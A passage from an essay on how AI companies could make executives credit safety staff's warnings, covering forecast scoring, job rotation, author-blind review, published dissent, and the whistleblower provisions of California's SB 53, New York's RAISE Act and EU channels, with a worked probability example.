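The objector scores worst, so a company that suspects its safety staff of raising false alarms could check by scoring them. The product lead also scores slightly worse than someone who gives the same middling answer every time, which the company would miss if it scored only its safety staff.

The Basel Committee already tells banks to compare their risk estimates regularly with actual results. Montanari and Nunnari's urn experiment suggests that executives would use a similar record for safety staff's warnings if they had one.

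The method is weakest for catastrophes, the dangers that matter most, because nobody can build up a record of forecasting them. Even for common faults, there may be too few releases to judge by, as there were with OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o. The questions also have to be answerable even if the company acts on the warning, or the record will leave out the best forecasts.

**Rotation.** If people moved between product and safety jobs, more of the warnings would come from people who had shipped products. The Basel Committee reports that some banks encourage or require similar moves. It says these moves can raise the standing of risk work and help each side understand the other, but warns that risk managers shouldn't oversee activities they used to run.

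Rotation could also recreate the problem at HBOS, where risk directors had future careers in other divisions to protect. An AI company could reduce this problem by promising that people who leave the safety team won't be moved to a product they have just reviewed. That would be hard in a company with one main product. Rotation also takes people away from work that needs years of experience, such as testing whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen.

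A company could remove the author's name and team from a safety finding, and reveal them only after the executive reading it has written down an estimate of the danger. An executive who doesn't know who wrote the finding can't discount it because of the author's job. Some journals hide authors' names from reviewers for a similar reason.

Hiding who wrote a warning would often fail at an AI company. If only one team tests for biological weapons, everyone will know where a report on biological weapons came from. Hiding the author also removes useful information about how reliable they are. The company could keep that information by replacing the author's job title with their past scores. An executive would then see, for example, that the author raises false alarms about 10% of the time, but not whether they build models or attack them.

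This would work best for findings that come from several kinds of staff, such as ordinary reports of bad behaviour by a model. It would also be cheap to test with an experiment like the one on executives suggested earlier.

**Published dissent.** In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. The report came with reviews from METR and from Anthropic's own alignment stress-testing team, whose job is to look for flaws in arguments like the report's. Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning.

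Publishing the safety staff's internal reviews lets outside experts judge whether the criticisms have merit. Executives may be no more likely to believe the critics, but their opinion of the safety team matters less. Publication also makes a serious objection harder to ignore. However, staff may soften a review if they know that competitors and journalists will read it, and a company can always stop publishing. The practice will be tested when a company publishes an internal review that rejects the company's main conclusion.

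### Whistleblower laws

Employees who fear losing their jobs may not give warnings at all. The California Legislature tried to change this at AI companies with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which the governor approved that September.

The law forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate the problem. If an employee proves that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed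 them anyway. This burden of proof could matter a great deal in disputes like those over the firings of Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister, where each side gives a different reason.

Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for any employee who, in the words of the California Legislature's summary, "believes in good faith" that there is such a danger or breach. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update that employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports and its responses.

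The duty to report back is the closest American AI law comes to requiring an answer to a warning. It is weaker than the written answers described above because the company has to say what it did but not why. It is also slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after finding that the model might be critically dangerous, so a quarterly summary could easily reach the directors after a launch.

### Who is left out

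SB 53's new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most safety researchers and red teamers, but probably not Coxon, who trained models, Hitzig, who worked partly on pricing, or the model designers who doubted OpenAI's flattering update. The designers' warning and Sinha's warning about romantic chatbots would also have failed the law's test for danger, because neither concerned a large enough catastrophe.

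People outside safety teams do have some legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. But a model can be dangerous even when no law has been broken, and a product engineer who reports that kind of danger has much less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

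Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the rule that employers must post notice of these rights, but thinks the protections fall short. Another drawback of the narrow coverage is that a channel meant only for safety staff reveals the writer's job before anyone opens the message. An anonymous channel open to everyone would hide whether a warning came from a safety officer or an engineer, a little like review with roles hidden.

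The list of people an employee may safely report to also matters. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, a private evaluator. SB 53's list doesn't include private evaluators, even though they may understand a technical finding better than anyone in the attorney general's office.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no whistleblower section. It has less need of one because New York's general law protects current and former employees and contractors who report dangers to public health or safety, even when no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI describes California's general protections as narrower. An engineer outside the safety team may therefore be better protected in New York than in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

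In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened a channel for people who work for or with AI developers to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered such reports. It protects people based on their connection with the company, whatever their job there. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would also cover employees and contractors in any role, including those who report a danger that breaks no law.

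### Anonymity and its limits

A promise of anonymity does little to protect a whistleblower if the chief executive tries to identify them. According to the Bank of England, Barclays received an anonymous letter containing allegations in June 2016, and its chief executive, James Staley, tried to find out who had sent it. The FCA and the PRA fined Staley £642,430 and ordered Barclays to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowing. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Regulators Fine Barclays' CEO for Errors of Judgement* (2018) notes that this was the first case under the senior managers regime and that Staley kept his job. Personal liability thus protected whistleblowers too, because it gave executives a reason not to pursue them.

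At an AI company, the content of a technical warning may be enough to identify its author, because perhaps five people have run the test it describes and the executive knows all of them.

### Protected but not believed

Legal protection makes it safer to warn, which changes who warns and how sure they are. Suppose that employees who could lose their jobs for warning speak up before 40% of dangerous launches and 2% of safe ones. A warning from them would raise the estimated risk that a launch is dangerous from 5% to 51%. Suppose that once the law protects them, they speak up before 80% of dangerous launches and 10% of safe ones. A warning would then raise the risk to about 30%. Each warning is weaker evidence because employees no longer need to be as sure before giving one. But 30% is still well above the 10% at which the manager should wait, and the company now hears warnings before twice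 as many dangerous launches.

The company benefits only if the manager makes that calculation fairly. A manager who sees more warnings and more false alarms may decide that staff are complaining out of habit, and discount their warnings more than before. Nothing in SB 53 prevents this. The law can stop a company from firing a safety researcher for making a report, and can require it to send her monthly updates, but the people who decide on launches can still discount her warnings because warning is her job.
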